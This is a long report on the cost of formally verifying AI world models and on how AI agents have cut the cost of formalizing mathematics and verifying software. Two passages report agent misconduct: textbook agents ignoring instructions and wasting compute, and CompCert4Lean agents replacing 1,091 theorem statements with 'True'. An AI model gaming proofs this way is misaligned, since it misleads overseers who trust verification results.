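Choosing between the two rules means guessing how tightly the parts of a model interact. Suppose the million lines consist of 115 blocks, each the size of seL4. If the blocks are independent, each takes 12 person-years. Under the square rule, each interacting pair adds another 24. If all 6,555 pairs interact, the total is 159,000 person-years. If each block interacts with only four others, there are 230 interacting pairs and the total is about 6,900.

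The square rule probably overestimates the effort for a whole project, since it comes from the proofs of single theorems, but simple proportion probably underestimates it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how a minor lemma can turn out to need extra machinery, which engineers then have to work into every theorem that depends on it. In a larger project, more theorems are likely to depend on each lemma.

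### How long are scientific models?

Existing simulations are a rough guide to how many lines of code a world model might need. The table combines line counts from *Mind the hubris* (2022), *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) and *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023).

| Program | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Model of the heart | 50,000 |
| Atmosphere in a US government weather model | 377,000 |
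| Average global climate model | 500,000 |
| Nuclear weapons simulation | 500,000 |
| Quantum chemistry program | 750,000 |
| CESM, a very large climate model | 1,300,000 |

A million lines is therefore about the length of one large scientific model, and far short of a model of everything. In *The software architecture of climate models*, Alexander and Easterbrook (2015) found that even among eight climate models, the longest had 20 times as many lines as the shortest. They counted only the code used in a given run, because their earlier counts had mostly reflected how many options each model offered.

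Alexander and Easterbrook defend line counts as a rough measure of how many physical processes a model includes, but only when comparing programs of the same type in the same language. Applying a rate from a kernel in C to a climate model in Fortran breaks both conditions. Line counts are especially misleading for learned models. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, has 5,417 lines of core code. At seL4's rates, verifying it would take 7 to 16 person-years, but those lines only set up and run a neural network. Its forecasts depend on parameters learned from past weather, which a line count doesn't include.

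A world model also has a different role from seL4's code, because the proof is about the controller and takes the model as given. A line of the model may therefore be more like a line of seL4's specification, which has about 4,900 lines by Heiser's count. seL4 took 2.4 to 5.1 person-years per thousand lines of specification, and using that rate would raise the proportional estimates by almost 80%. But a mathematical model can be much shorter than a simulation. It doesn't need code to divide work among processors, and it can sometimes replace a complicated process with a range of possible outcomes.

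### Three cases

The lengths in this table are assumptions, and each range runs from the 12 person-year starting point to the 25.

| Case | Assumed lines | Person-years, proportional | Person-years, square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified firewall | 10,000 | 14–29 | 16–33 |
| Model of one power grid | 100,000 | 140–290 | 1,600–3,300 |
| Model of much of science and society | 10 million | 14,000–29,000 | 16–33 million |

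**The firewall.** The scaling rule hardly matters for the firewall because it is close to seL4 in size. *Protocols to Code* (Pereira, Limbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes a good precedent, the verification of the router software for SCION, a redesigned internet architecture that already carries payments between Swiss banks. Like a firewall, the router checks each packet of data and decides whether to let it through. Another team had written the router's 4,700 lines of Go for speed, without verification in mind.

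Verifying the code took roughly 2.5 person-years, and proving the protocol secure took another two to three. The total is about one person-year per thousand lines, so a 10,000-line firewall would take 10 to 12 person-years. This rate is somewhat below seL4's lower rate. The researchers reduced the work of verifying the code by using a tool that finds much of the proof automatically. They wrote only 2.8 lines of specification and annotation for each line of code, but they assumed the behaviour of outside libraries without proving it.

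Other small programs have taken far more work per line. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) reports about 26 person-months for some 400 lines of C that manage memory in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. At that rate, the firewall would take 54 person-years. The memory manager itself took about 14 of the 26 months, and some of the rest produced a framework that other projects can reuse. Counting only the 14 months gives 29 person-years, the same as the estimate from seL4's higher rate. The Zephyr code is hard to verify because several tasks can run it at once, but the SCION router is also concurrent, so the tools and the properties proved must account for some of the difference in work per line.

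**The power grid.** This estimate assumes 100,000 lines, about a quarter of the length of the US weather model's atmosphere code, because the grid model could treat the weather as a set of ranges. For the grid, the choice of scaling rule changes the estimated person-years by a factor of more than ten.

One reason to expect something near the lower figures is that engineers can define a transformer once and reuse the definition for the thousands a grid may have. However, all the generators on a connected grid share the same frequency, so the sudden loss of one affects the rest. A proof about frequency would have to cover the whole grid, while a proof about overloading one local line might not.

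**Science and society.** Kolly and Segerie compare the full world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, Grand Theft Auto and Kerbal Space Program. The model would cover every scale from quantum chemistry upwards, but use the finer scales only where they matter. For example, it has to include reactions that might cause an explosion when a robot is running a chemistry experiment, but it can usually ignore molecules when the robot is only moving around the room.

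A world model of ten million lines would be as long as 20 average climate models. That may well be too short, because Kolly and Segerie say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilization the model must include. Under the square rule, even ten million lines would take a million people at least 16 years. Such a model is therefore only realistic if its parts can stay mostly independent.

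Climate modellers have had mixed success at keeping the parts of their models independent because, as Alexander and Easterbrook put it, "nature itself isn't modular". In CESM, the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice are separate components that exchange heat and water through a central program, so modellers can change one without rewriting the others. But this makes the central program hard to build, because it has to handle the exchanges between every pair of components that interact. The European models that Alexander and Easterbrook examined simplify the central program by putting land inside the atmosphere component and sea ice inside the ocean component, which ties those parts more closely together.

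### Would it cost less than the Large Hadron Collider?

Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that Dalrymple thought the full model would cost less than the collider. To test this against historical rates, we can convert the collider's cost into person-years.

CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, puts construction at 6,510 million Swiss francs, of which 2,178 million went on personnel and 4,332 million on materials. Some comparisons use a lower figure because CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* now lists only materials. CERN's *Cost comparisons* treats 4.6 billion francs as about $4 billion, so the full cost comes to roughly $5.7 billion. For the wage, Easterbrook (2010), in *What's the Pricetag on a Global Climate Model?*, assumes $150,000 a year for a climate scientist, including overheads. The calculation is then:

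$5.7 billion ÷ $150,000 ≈ 38,000 person-years

This figure is the number of person-years the collider's cost could pay for, not the number spent building it. It excludes most of other institutions' spending on the detectors, which would add about 15%. A higher wage would lower the figure, to about 23,000 person-years at $250,000 each, the most that seL4's published prices imply.

At $150,000 per person-year, the collider's budget would pay for 38,000 person-years. Dalrymple's claim therefore holds for the ten-million-line model if effort is proportional to size, because verifying the model would take 14,000 to 29,000 person-years. If effort grows with the square of size, the claim fails, because the model would cost at least 420 times as much as the collider. The collider's budget would then pay for verifying about 490,000 lines, roughly the size of an average climate model. For the claim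 to hold at ten million lines, each doubling in size could multiply the effort by at most about 2.2, even starting from seL4's lower figure.

Historical rates are a harder test than Dalrymple's claim has to pass, because he expected AI systems close to human level to write most of the model while people checked it line by line. The same applies to another part of the plan, a review of two million scientific papers, which Kolly and Segerie consider "only a bit more difficult" than having an AI program a realistic video game. People would need about 1,000 person-years to do the review at an hour per paper, or about 8,000 at a day per paper. Kolly and Segerie expect only a handful of the papers to contain crucial information, so most of the work would be sifting, which suits AI. Turning the crucial information into precise definitions would be slower. If one paper in a hundred needed a month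 of expert work, that would add about 1,700 person-years.

Several commenters on the post doubted the comparison with the collider. One, who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person, found it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the collider. This commenter also understood the plan to require formally verifying everything on the computers involved, which would add a lot of software to the total. Another, with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation, wrote that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. That commenter was also sceptical of the word "only" in Kolly and Segerie's statement that the model need only cover quantum chemistry and above.

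One of the post's two authors later reviewed the plan's progress and named the lack of prototypes as the main concern. A prototype would also help estimate costs, because even a small world model with a record of the hours spent on it would be better evidence than a kernel.

### How ARIA's criteria shrink the task

ARIA's programme never set out to build the full model within its own lifetime. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple listed seven criteria for early applications, and two of them exclude most of the hard science:

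- **Known in principle.** Scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts", or less ideally that the calculations are slow.
- **Predictable in principle.** Small differences in the starting conditions don't overwhelm the forecast.

Building a system can take much less work if the research behind it has already been done. Easterbrook estimates that developing a leading climate model takes about 1,000 person-years, largely because the modellers have to do the research as they go. But he says, as a complete guess, that ten people could rebuild an existing model from scratch in about five years, including testing and validation. That is about 50 person-years, a twentieth of the original effort.

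Under three other criteria, an application should come in several sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today. It should already have some method of prediction or control for comparison, and better control of it at large scale should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If a team recorded its effort on a small, a medium and a large version, it would have direct evidence of how effort scales, which matters most to the extrapolation. The evidence would be incomplete because Dalrymple measures size by the number of things in the model, and adding more transformers of the same kind makes the calculations larger but adds few new definitions.

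The remaining two criteria are a need for high trust, and data that is either unbiased or comes with a plan for dealing with bias. A power grid seems to meet all seven, and energy is the first area on Dalrymple's list. Some of the others fit less well. One is weather and climate prediction, where small errors in the starting conditions limit weather forecasts to a couple of weeks. Another is epidemics, which depend partly on how people respond to them.

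At $150,000 per person-year, the grid model would cost $21 million to $43 million under simple proportion, and $240 million to $500 million under the square rule. The lower range would fit within ARIA's £59 million budget, though the programme also has to pay for much other work. The upper range wouldn't, but a grid operator might still find the model worth paying for if its benefits reached hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

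### What the estimate leaves out

The extrapolation covers verification but not the work of finding out how the world behaves. If Easterbrook's 1,000 person-years produced a model of average length, that is two person-years per thousand lines, about the same as verifying it at seL4's rates. Writing ten million lines at this rate would take 20,000 person-years. Adding the proportional estimate for verification gives a total of 34,000 to 49,000, so even under simple proportion the full model might take more work than the collider. If the project could rebuild existing models at Easterbrook's lower rate, that would add only about 1,000 person-years to the verification estimate.

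Validation can also take a lot of time that is hard to plan for. A scientist who worked on the EC-Earth climate model described one case in a comment on Easterbrook's post. While the team was preparing the model's ocean, the simulated North Atlantic fell into something close to an ice age around 1850 and then recovered. The team had to work out whether this was a fault in the model or something the real ocean could do. They decided the real ocean could do it and kept the run, with a note attached.

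The estimate also assumes that everyone agrees on the specification. The seL4 team could write its own, but in Dalrymple's early plan, groups with conflicting aims would have to negotiate one. Kolly and Segerie ask who would take part (countries, companies, future generations) and how much weight each would get. None of the verification projects provides a rate for this kind of negotiation.

Upkeep adds work for as long as the model is in use. Developers kept changing the SCION router during its verification, and the annotated copy soon fell behind, so Pereira and colleagues began bringing in the changes every week. This was manageable because their tool checks each function separately, so most changes affected only a small part of the proof. By contrast, re-verifying seL4 after the change for faster replies took about a twelfth of the effort of verifying the kernel. If a grid model needed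 one comparable change a year, upkeep would take as much effort as the original proof in about 12 years.

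## How much has AI cut the cost of formalizing mathematics?

The figures from seL4, Flyspeck and mathlib are mostly for proofs that people wrote by hand. AI agents have since taken over much of that work in mathematics, and formal proofs that would have taken people months or years now take days. The saving in money is smaller. AI cut the cost of formalizing one graduate textbook by somewhere between almost nothing and a factor of 15, depending on how fast people would have worked.

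### How an AI agent formalizes a proof

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for agents, which here means language models that can edit files, search mathlib and run Lean by themselves. The paper illustrates the platform with the theorem that if you mark more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one marked corner has √n or more marked neighbours.

The agent first makes a plan by splitting the written proof into lemmas and noting which ones depend on which. Its plan for the cube theorem uses four lemmas. One of them concerns a network and a matrix that records its links with the numbers −1, 0 and 1. Some point in the network must have at least as many links as the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how far the matrix can stretch a vector.

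The agent then states each lemma in Lean, with `sorry` in place of its proof. Lean accepts this placeholder, so the agent can confirm that the theorem follows from the four lemmas before proving any of them.

Next it attempts a proof and runs Lean, which reports any line that fails and what remained to be proved there. Many failures have little to do with the mathematical idea. In the lemma about networks, mathlib numbers the eigenvalues from 0 while the points have their own names, so the proof first has to match the two, a step that a textbook wouldn't mention.

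The agent uses the error message to repair the proof. It may correct a line, search mathlib for a missing fact or split the lemma into smaller ones. If the lemma is false as written, the agent can prove its negation, so everyone else knows the plan must change. The job is finished when Lean accepts the theorem and no `sorry` is left.

Large projects run many agents at once. When agents share files, they interfere with each other's edits, and a change to one lemma can force Lean to recheck everything that depends on it. Prove2Me avoids this by storing each statement separately from its proof. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) instead organized some 30,000 agents much like a software company. Some wrote statements, others proved them, and two reviewers checked each submission, one for the mathematics and one for the code. Only about one agent in nine produced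 work that went into the final version.

### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

The times in this table cover formalization but not the discovery of the proof.

| Result | Finished | Lines of Lean | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 25,000 | 3 weeks |
| Sphere packing in 8 dimensions | January 2026 | 60,000 | 5 days for the last part |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | February 2026 | 120,000 | 2 weeks |
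| Graduate textbook | March 2026 | 130,000 | 1 week |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 13 million | 11 days |
| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | | 17 hours |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 2026 | | about a day |
| Local smoothing conjecture | October 2026 | | about a day |
| Quantum chromodynamics | October 2026 | | up to 4 weeks |

The prime number theorem approximates how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers, and its strong version puts a tighter limit on the error. Math, Inc. formalized the strong version with its AI system, Gauss. A project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had worked for about 18 months on the ordinary version, so Gauss was about 26 times as fast in calendar time.

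That comparison overstates Gauss's advantage. Kontorovich said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers had volunteered a few hours at weekends, and that a workshop group then proved the remaining goals in five eight-hour days. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), Lean user Jason Rute pointed out that many of the volunteers were still learning Lean and that other people had probably formalized the theorem faster. Gauss also adapted three files from the human project.

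**Sphere packing.** Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's problem in 2016, and in early 2024 she and the student Sidharth Hariharan started to formalize the solution. By January 2026 their team had about 20,000 lines of Lean and a blueprint (a detailed written plan of the definitions and lemmas). *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Math, Inc.'s AI system, Gauss, then completed the proof in five days. The code grew to 80,000 lines, and a later pass cut it to 60,000. The team had expected to take six more months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the company had given Gauss only the original paper for that case.

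Gloeckle and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used Claude 4.5 Opus agents to formalize a graduate combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages. They picked out 340 main theorems and definitions, and the agents formalized all of them. The computing cost about $100,000, or $200 a page.

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It is the largest Lean proof so far, more than five times the length of mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and that the work succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the fifth morning the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

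After the 88-hour search for the Navier–Stokes proof in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI used a different model, GPT-6 Astra, to formalize it in 17 hours. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results in three more fields, which 张 (2026) dates in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October and had the proof in Lean the next day. It had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve, on 16 October, and that also took one more day to formalize. Its proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined took four weeks to formalize, from 18 September to 16 October.

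By then few people needed to write Lean themselves. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) said in September that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had "hardly caused a stir".

But AI now finds proofs faster than anyone formalizes them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists well over a hundred papers that OpenAI's model had produced by early October. Some had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of those "could have issues". A formal proof may also cover only part of a result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers from December about four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers claim there are infinitely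 many.

### How large is the saving?

Gauss finished the last part of formalizing sphere packing in eight dimensions in five days, about 36 times faster than the six months the team had expected. People had already spent about 23 months on the project, so Gauss shortened the whole project by about a fifth, from an expected 29 months to about 23. Neither figure can be converted to dollars, since Math, Inc. hasn't disclosed how much computing it used.

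The textbook has a published price, so it allows a fuller comparison. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 rule of thumb that a person takes one working week to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. At that rate, 500 pages would take 20,000 hours, or 10 person-years, and would cost $1.5 million at $150,000 per person-year.

| Measure | People | AI | Factor |
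|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.5 million | $100,000 | 15 |
| Elapsed time, with ten people | 1 year | 1 week | about 50 |
| Human hours | 20,000 | 85 | about 235 |

The 85 hours are based on the assumption that someone would take 15 minutes to check each of the 340 main statements against the book. They exclude the time Gloeckle and colleagues spent building their system.

Human hours fall the most because agents do nearly all the writing. The saving in dollars is smaller because the agents' computing costs money. Running more agents at once can shorten the elapsed time but doesn't reduce the cost.

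Even the factor of 15 may be too high. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the $100,000 they spent is no more than the salaries of a team of human experts would have been. At $150,000 a year, $100,000 pays one expert for eight months, and that expert would have to formalize about 15 pages a week to finish in time. If experts can now work that fast, the AI saved almost no money. However, Gloeckle and colleagues think a better-run system could cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10 with the same model. About half of the text their agents read went to agents that never resumed after a restart.

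Mixing these measures can produce very large factors. Cook guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalize as a page of a textbook, so the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take people 132,800 hours. Dividing by OpenAI's 17 hours gives a factor of about 7,800, but this compares human effort with the elapsed time of a computer system. A reader commented under Cook's post that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. The comment gives no source, but if it is right, the factor in dollars is only about 13. That factor also depends on Cook's guess. If a research page took no longer than a textbook page, people would need 6,640 hours and, by the commenter's figures, would have cost less than the AI.

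Anthropic reports that the agents wrote about six billion tokens (a token is a short piece of a word) for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it gives no price. Gloeckle and colleagues paid about $25 per million tokens written, while a calculation by Willison implies $50 for GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, the writing would have cost $150,000 to $300,000. Writing made up only a seventh of the bill in the textbook project, because agents read far more than they write. If the ratio was the same here, the proof cost roughly $1 million to $2 million, the equivalent of 7 to 14 person-years.

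People would almost certainly have needed more than that. Flyspeck took about 20 person-years, and Chen and colleagues note that Kevin Buzzard, who has five years of funding to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, has said the project is too much for one person. But the length of the AI proof is a poor guide to how much more people would have needed, because they would surely have written a far shorter one. At Flyspeck's rate, 13 million lines would take 520 person-years. Gauss's sphere packing code, for example, reached 500,000 lines before Math, Inc. used Gauss to reduce it to 200,000.

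Formalizing smaller results can now be cheap. Anthropic's researchers took three days and used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

At $200 a page, formalizing the 4,800 pages in Wiedijk's estimate for undergraduate mathematics would cost about $1 million, compared with $21 million for the 140 person-years he estimated. This 22-fold reduction depends on every page being like those in the combinatorics textbook, and the result wouldn't yet be a well-organized library.

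### What the speed-up depends on

Gloeckle and colleagues chose their textbook partly because mathlib already had the groundwork for it. Where groundwork is missing, a team has to build it or assume it. The company Axiom used AI to formalize a proof that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 246 apart. Chen, Hariharan and colleagues state in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* that the proof assumes one major earlier result, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem.

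In September 2025, Rute thought the lack of groundwork would stop Gauss's method from scaling to Fermat's Last Theorem. The strong prime number theorem had needed only about 30 new definitions, all basic, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem needs many difficult ones. Buzzard was also unsure how well AI would handle definitions. Claude finished the Fermat proof 11 months later, which is strong evidence that gaps in a library no longer stop AI. They still add to the cost, because much of the 13 million lines is mathematics that mathlib didn't have.

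The need for human blueprints has fallen even faster. For the strong prime number theorem, according to Poiroux, people wrote the blueprint and rewrote parts of it whenever Gauss got stuck, sometimes breaking one step into a network of smaller ones. For eight-dimensional sphere packing, Gauss relied on the team's blueprint and definitions, but it formalized the 24-dimensional case from the paper, with the eight-dimensional code already done. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and gave occasional advice about priorities. The agents still used earlier human work, following part of the blueprint from Buzzard's project and adapting 106 files from that project and another.

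All these cases began with a complete written proof, whether a person or an AI had found it. The textbook project suggests what can happen without one. Some agents went against their instructions and tried to prove theorems that the book cites without proving. To prove one of these, a formula for the number of ways to cover a board with dominoes, they started building a large theory and left it unfinished, which took computing power away from the theorems they were supposed to prove.

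This limits what the speed-up implies for a world model. The equations for power flow are in textbooks, so formalizing them should resemble the combinatorics project. But no textbook contains a proof that a new controller keeps the grid safe, so AI would have to find that proof as well as formalize it. The Navier–Stokes result shows that AI can find very hard proofs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of that result in the "millions of dollars".

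### Can other people use the proofs?

Many formalization projects aim to build something other people can use. Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, and Hariharan's team wanted to understand it better and add to the library. Gauss's proof was correct but less useful for those purposes. Hariharan and colleagues found that it repeated arguments instead of using general lemmas, and gave trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 their own proofs while other proofs ran to hundreds of lines. They report that cleaning up the code was harder than generating it.

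Lean users had found similar faults in the formalization of the strong prime number theorem. One searched the code and found neither of the two main commands that Lean users rely on to organize mathematical ideas. Another ran an automatic search and found duplicated lemmas, as well as facts already in mathlib. Kim Morrison argued that AI systems also need to repair their proofs when Lean and mathlib change.

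Duplicate definitions are harder to remove once later work builds on them. In the textbook, different agents defined the same kind of list of numbers three times. Gloeckle and colleagues' system then created a shared definition to replace all three. The agents switched two of the files to it, but the third had 8,000 lines built on its own definition, so they proved the two definitions equivalent and kept both.

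AI companies have started to treat cleaning up AI-written proofs as part of the job. In *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues describe a last stage in which they reviewed the AI's code and reorganized it into a library. The Fermat proof also shows some progress. Anthropic concedes that mathlib wouldn't accept it as it stands, but Buzzard sees the way its layers rest on one another as evidence that AI-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". So far, it is mainly AI that can build on them. People who want to read, maintain or teach from the proofs need them to be much shorter, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

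The maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project checked Gauss's code for altered definitions and extra assumptions and found none. They still didn't merge it, because it fell short of their editorial standards, which are looser than mathlib's. They asked volunteers to join a weekly online session to shorten, generalize and reorganize the code, which Gauss had written in five days.

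## How much has AI cut the cost of verifying software?

AI has cut the human effort of verifying software by a factor of roughly 30 for an expert who plans the proof and directs AI agents, judging by the one recent project similar enough to seL4 to compare. Several groups have also tested AI systems on individual lemmas from seL4's proof. The systems proved between half and three-quarters of them, but those rates are a poor measure of the effort saved.

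### How software proofs differ from mathematics

Most theorems about software describe what a piece of code does to the computer's state. They often have the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the program C runs, Q is true afterwards. For example, one seL4 lemma is about a function that swaps the contents of two slots holding access rights. If the kernel's memory has no dangling pointers (pointers to objects that no longer exist) before the swap, it has none afterwards.

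The human proof of this lemma takes three steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models of late 2025, on the lemma. Both identified the kind of proof it needed, but misused `wp`, a command that seL4's proofs rely on for reasoning about programs, and cited lemmas that don't exist. They still failed after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle.

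A model trained on many textbooks has learned the standard facts of algebra, but a kernel proof relies mostly on facts about that kernel. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 67,000 theorems and lemmas in the seL4 kernel's proof repository, spread over 2,016 files, and a typical one depends on a long chain of others. Short sequences of steps, such as rewriting a goal, simplifying it and applying a lemma, recur throughout the proofs. This repetition should suit AI, but whether a sequence works depends on which assumptions and lemmas are available at that point.

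Code also keeps changing, and its proofs have to change with it, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem will be the same next year.

### Tests on seL4's lemmas

Because seL4's proof is public, researchers can remove the human proof of a lemma, ask an AI system for a new one and let Isabelle check it. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 steps from seL4's proofs, each with a written explanation of what it does. They tested the model, which writes a whole proof in one go, on 660 theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proof. It proved 341 theorems (52%) with up to 256 tries at each, and 37% with up to five. In the category that connects the C code to the design, it proved 13 of 46. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27%, from Selene, which used GPT-4 and was tested on a different sample.

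The system from He and colleagues builds a proof one step at a time. A small trained model proposes 128 possible next steps, and Isabelle tries each of them. Other tools then discard any result that repeats an earlier one or has a counterexample, and the search continues from the results the model rates highest. If the search fails, the system passes the best unfinished attempts to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls on automatic provers. The filtering matters because most proposed steps don't help. For one basic lemma about adding signed numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and more than half of the rest led to false goals.

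This system proved 2,167 theorems, or 78% of those tested. Sledgehammer alone proved 40%. An earlier system, which used a model of the same size trained to write whole proofs, proved 8%.

Ahn and colleagues' system, PROMISE, searches seL4's existing proofs for points that resemble the current one and shows a language model which steps worked there, without training the model further. They tested it on 223 theorems at three levels of difficulty. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it proved 85 of the 100 easiest theorems and 40 of the 100 at the middle level. With the newer GPT-4.1, it proved only 69 and 33, perhaps because GPT-4.1 followed the system's detailed instructions too strictly. It proved 7 of the 23 hardest theorems, which the researchers tried only with a small open model.

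*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on a different set of 280 lemmas about C programs, 80 of them from Linux kernel code. Its agent can look up definitions, return to any earlier point in the proof and replace only the part that failed. It proved 168 lemmas, and all 280 attempts together cost about $31. A version that had to start again after every error proved only 105. Some of the 280 lemmas may be false, so the success rate on provable ones could be higher.

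| Test | Model | Theorems | Proved | Best rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 | 660 | 52% | 27%, on other theorems |
| He and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 | about 2,800 | 78% | 40% |
| Ahn and colleagues, two easier levels | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 63% | 28% |
| Afonso and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol | 280, none from seL4 | 60% | 47% |

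The three seL4 tests used small or old models, so they probably understate what AI can do now. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, get better results than systems built specially to search for proofs.

### Why a success rate isn't a saving in person-years

The two main proofs of seL4 took 11 person-years. He and colleagues' system proved 78% of the theorems, but the human proofs of those theorems contain only 36% of the lines. Human proofs average about 3 lines for the theorems it proved and about 16 for those it didn't. When the human proof was longer than ten lines, the system succeeded only about 20% of the time. If effort is proportional to proof length, AI would save about 4 person-years, compared with about 8.5 if effort were proportional to the number of theorems.

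Even that figure doesn't apply to a new kernel, because the tests used lemmas that the seL4 team had already formulated. Nearly all of these lemmas were true, small enough to prove on their own and stated in a form that later proofs could use. A team that starts from nothing has to find the invariants, split each main theorem into lemmas and discover which of its guesses are wrong. Most of the work on seL4's design proof went into invariants.

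Zhang and colleagues gave their model even more help by supplying the definitions and lemmas that each human proof had used. On one group of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. In a new project, someone would have to find those lemmas, and often they wouldn't exist yet.

He and colleagues also tried to measure effort directly. They gave their system the opening lines of each human proof, counted how many it needed to finish the proof, and estimated an average saving of 71%. That average counts a two-line proof as much as a hundred-line one. Also, people who had already found the whole proof wrote the opening lines, which often contain the main idea.

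In some newer benchmarks, the AI does more of the missing work. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), agents must find the invariants themselves and prove properties of designs for real systems, such as protocols that keep several computers in agreement even if some misbehave. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties (44%).

*Vero* (2026) goes further and tests whether agents can finish the proofs for a whole software repository and, in some runs, write the code as well. They fully succeeded in 82 of 344 runs, or 24%. In a typical success, nearly three-quarters of the proof lines were in helper lemmas that the agents invented. Some of the Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so they might have done better with more time.

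### Whole projects by AI agents

Finished projects are better evidence of cost because they include all the work that the lemma tests leave out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one of the most fully documented, in which Hickey alone directed a group of Claude agents for five weeks on consumer subscriptions. The agents spent most of that time formalizing number theory. In about the last week, they produced a small compiler, a program that switches between tasks, and a processor design, with some 22,000 lines of Lean.

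The compiler is tiny compared with CompCert. It has about 5,000 lines of Lean and covers a small language and a small set of instructions. The guarantee for the processor is also partial. In the first design Hickey submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from circuits the agents generated from Lean, and the rest from hardware code the agents wrote in the ordinary way. Hickey doesn't expect a physical chip until May 2027.

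Hickey wrote each goal in prose, and the agents turned it into a formal specification, a program, a proof and a simpler restatement of what they had proved. Hickey reviewed statements and designs but never a proof. Even so, Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, was engaged for about 37 hours over just under five days, or nearly eight hours a day.

The account gives no cost in dollars, because the subscriptions aren't priced per request. Hickey also withdrew an early estimate of how much verification adds to the cost of a program, after a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. That is a good reason to distrust any ratio from a single run.

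*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) directly compares AI and human work on a smaller project. CertiCoq is a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq. Experts had taken several months to prove one of its passes correct, in 5,300 lines. Claude Code proved a closely related pass in about 96 hours, in 7,800 lines. Paraskevopoulou guided it but wrote none of the proof. However, Claude Code used the experts' proof as a template, so part of the speed-up comes from their work.

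The same is true of a new version of CompCert, on a much larger scale. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert and a set of parallel agents rewrote the compiler's core in Lean in about six weeks. The corresponding part of the original, written in Rocq, has 149,000 lines. Writing that many lines at the rate of CompCert's first version would take 10.6 person-years, about 90 times as long. The expert sent the agents 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction.

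A factor of 90 would be far too high for a new compiler, because Leroy and his colleagues had already supplied the algorithms, the specification and a working proof of every theorem. A review found that the agents, despite having a specification to copy, had at first replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which made those theorems trivial to prove and useless.

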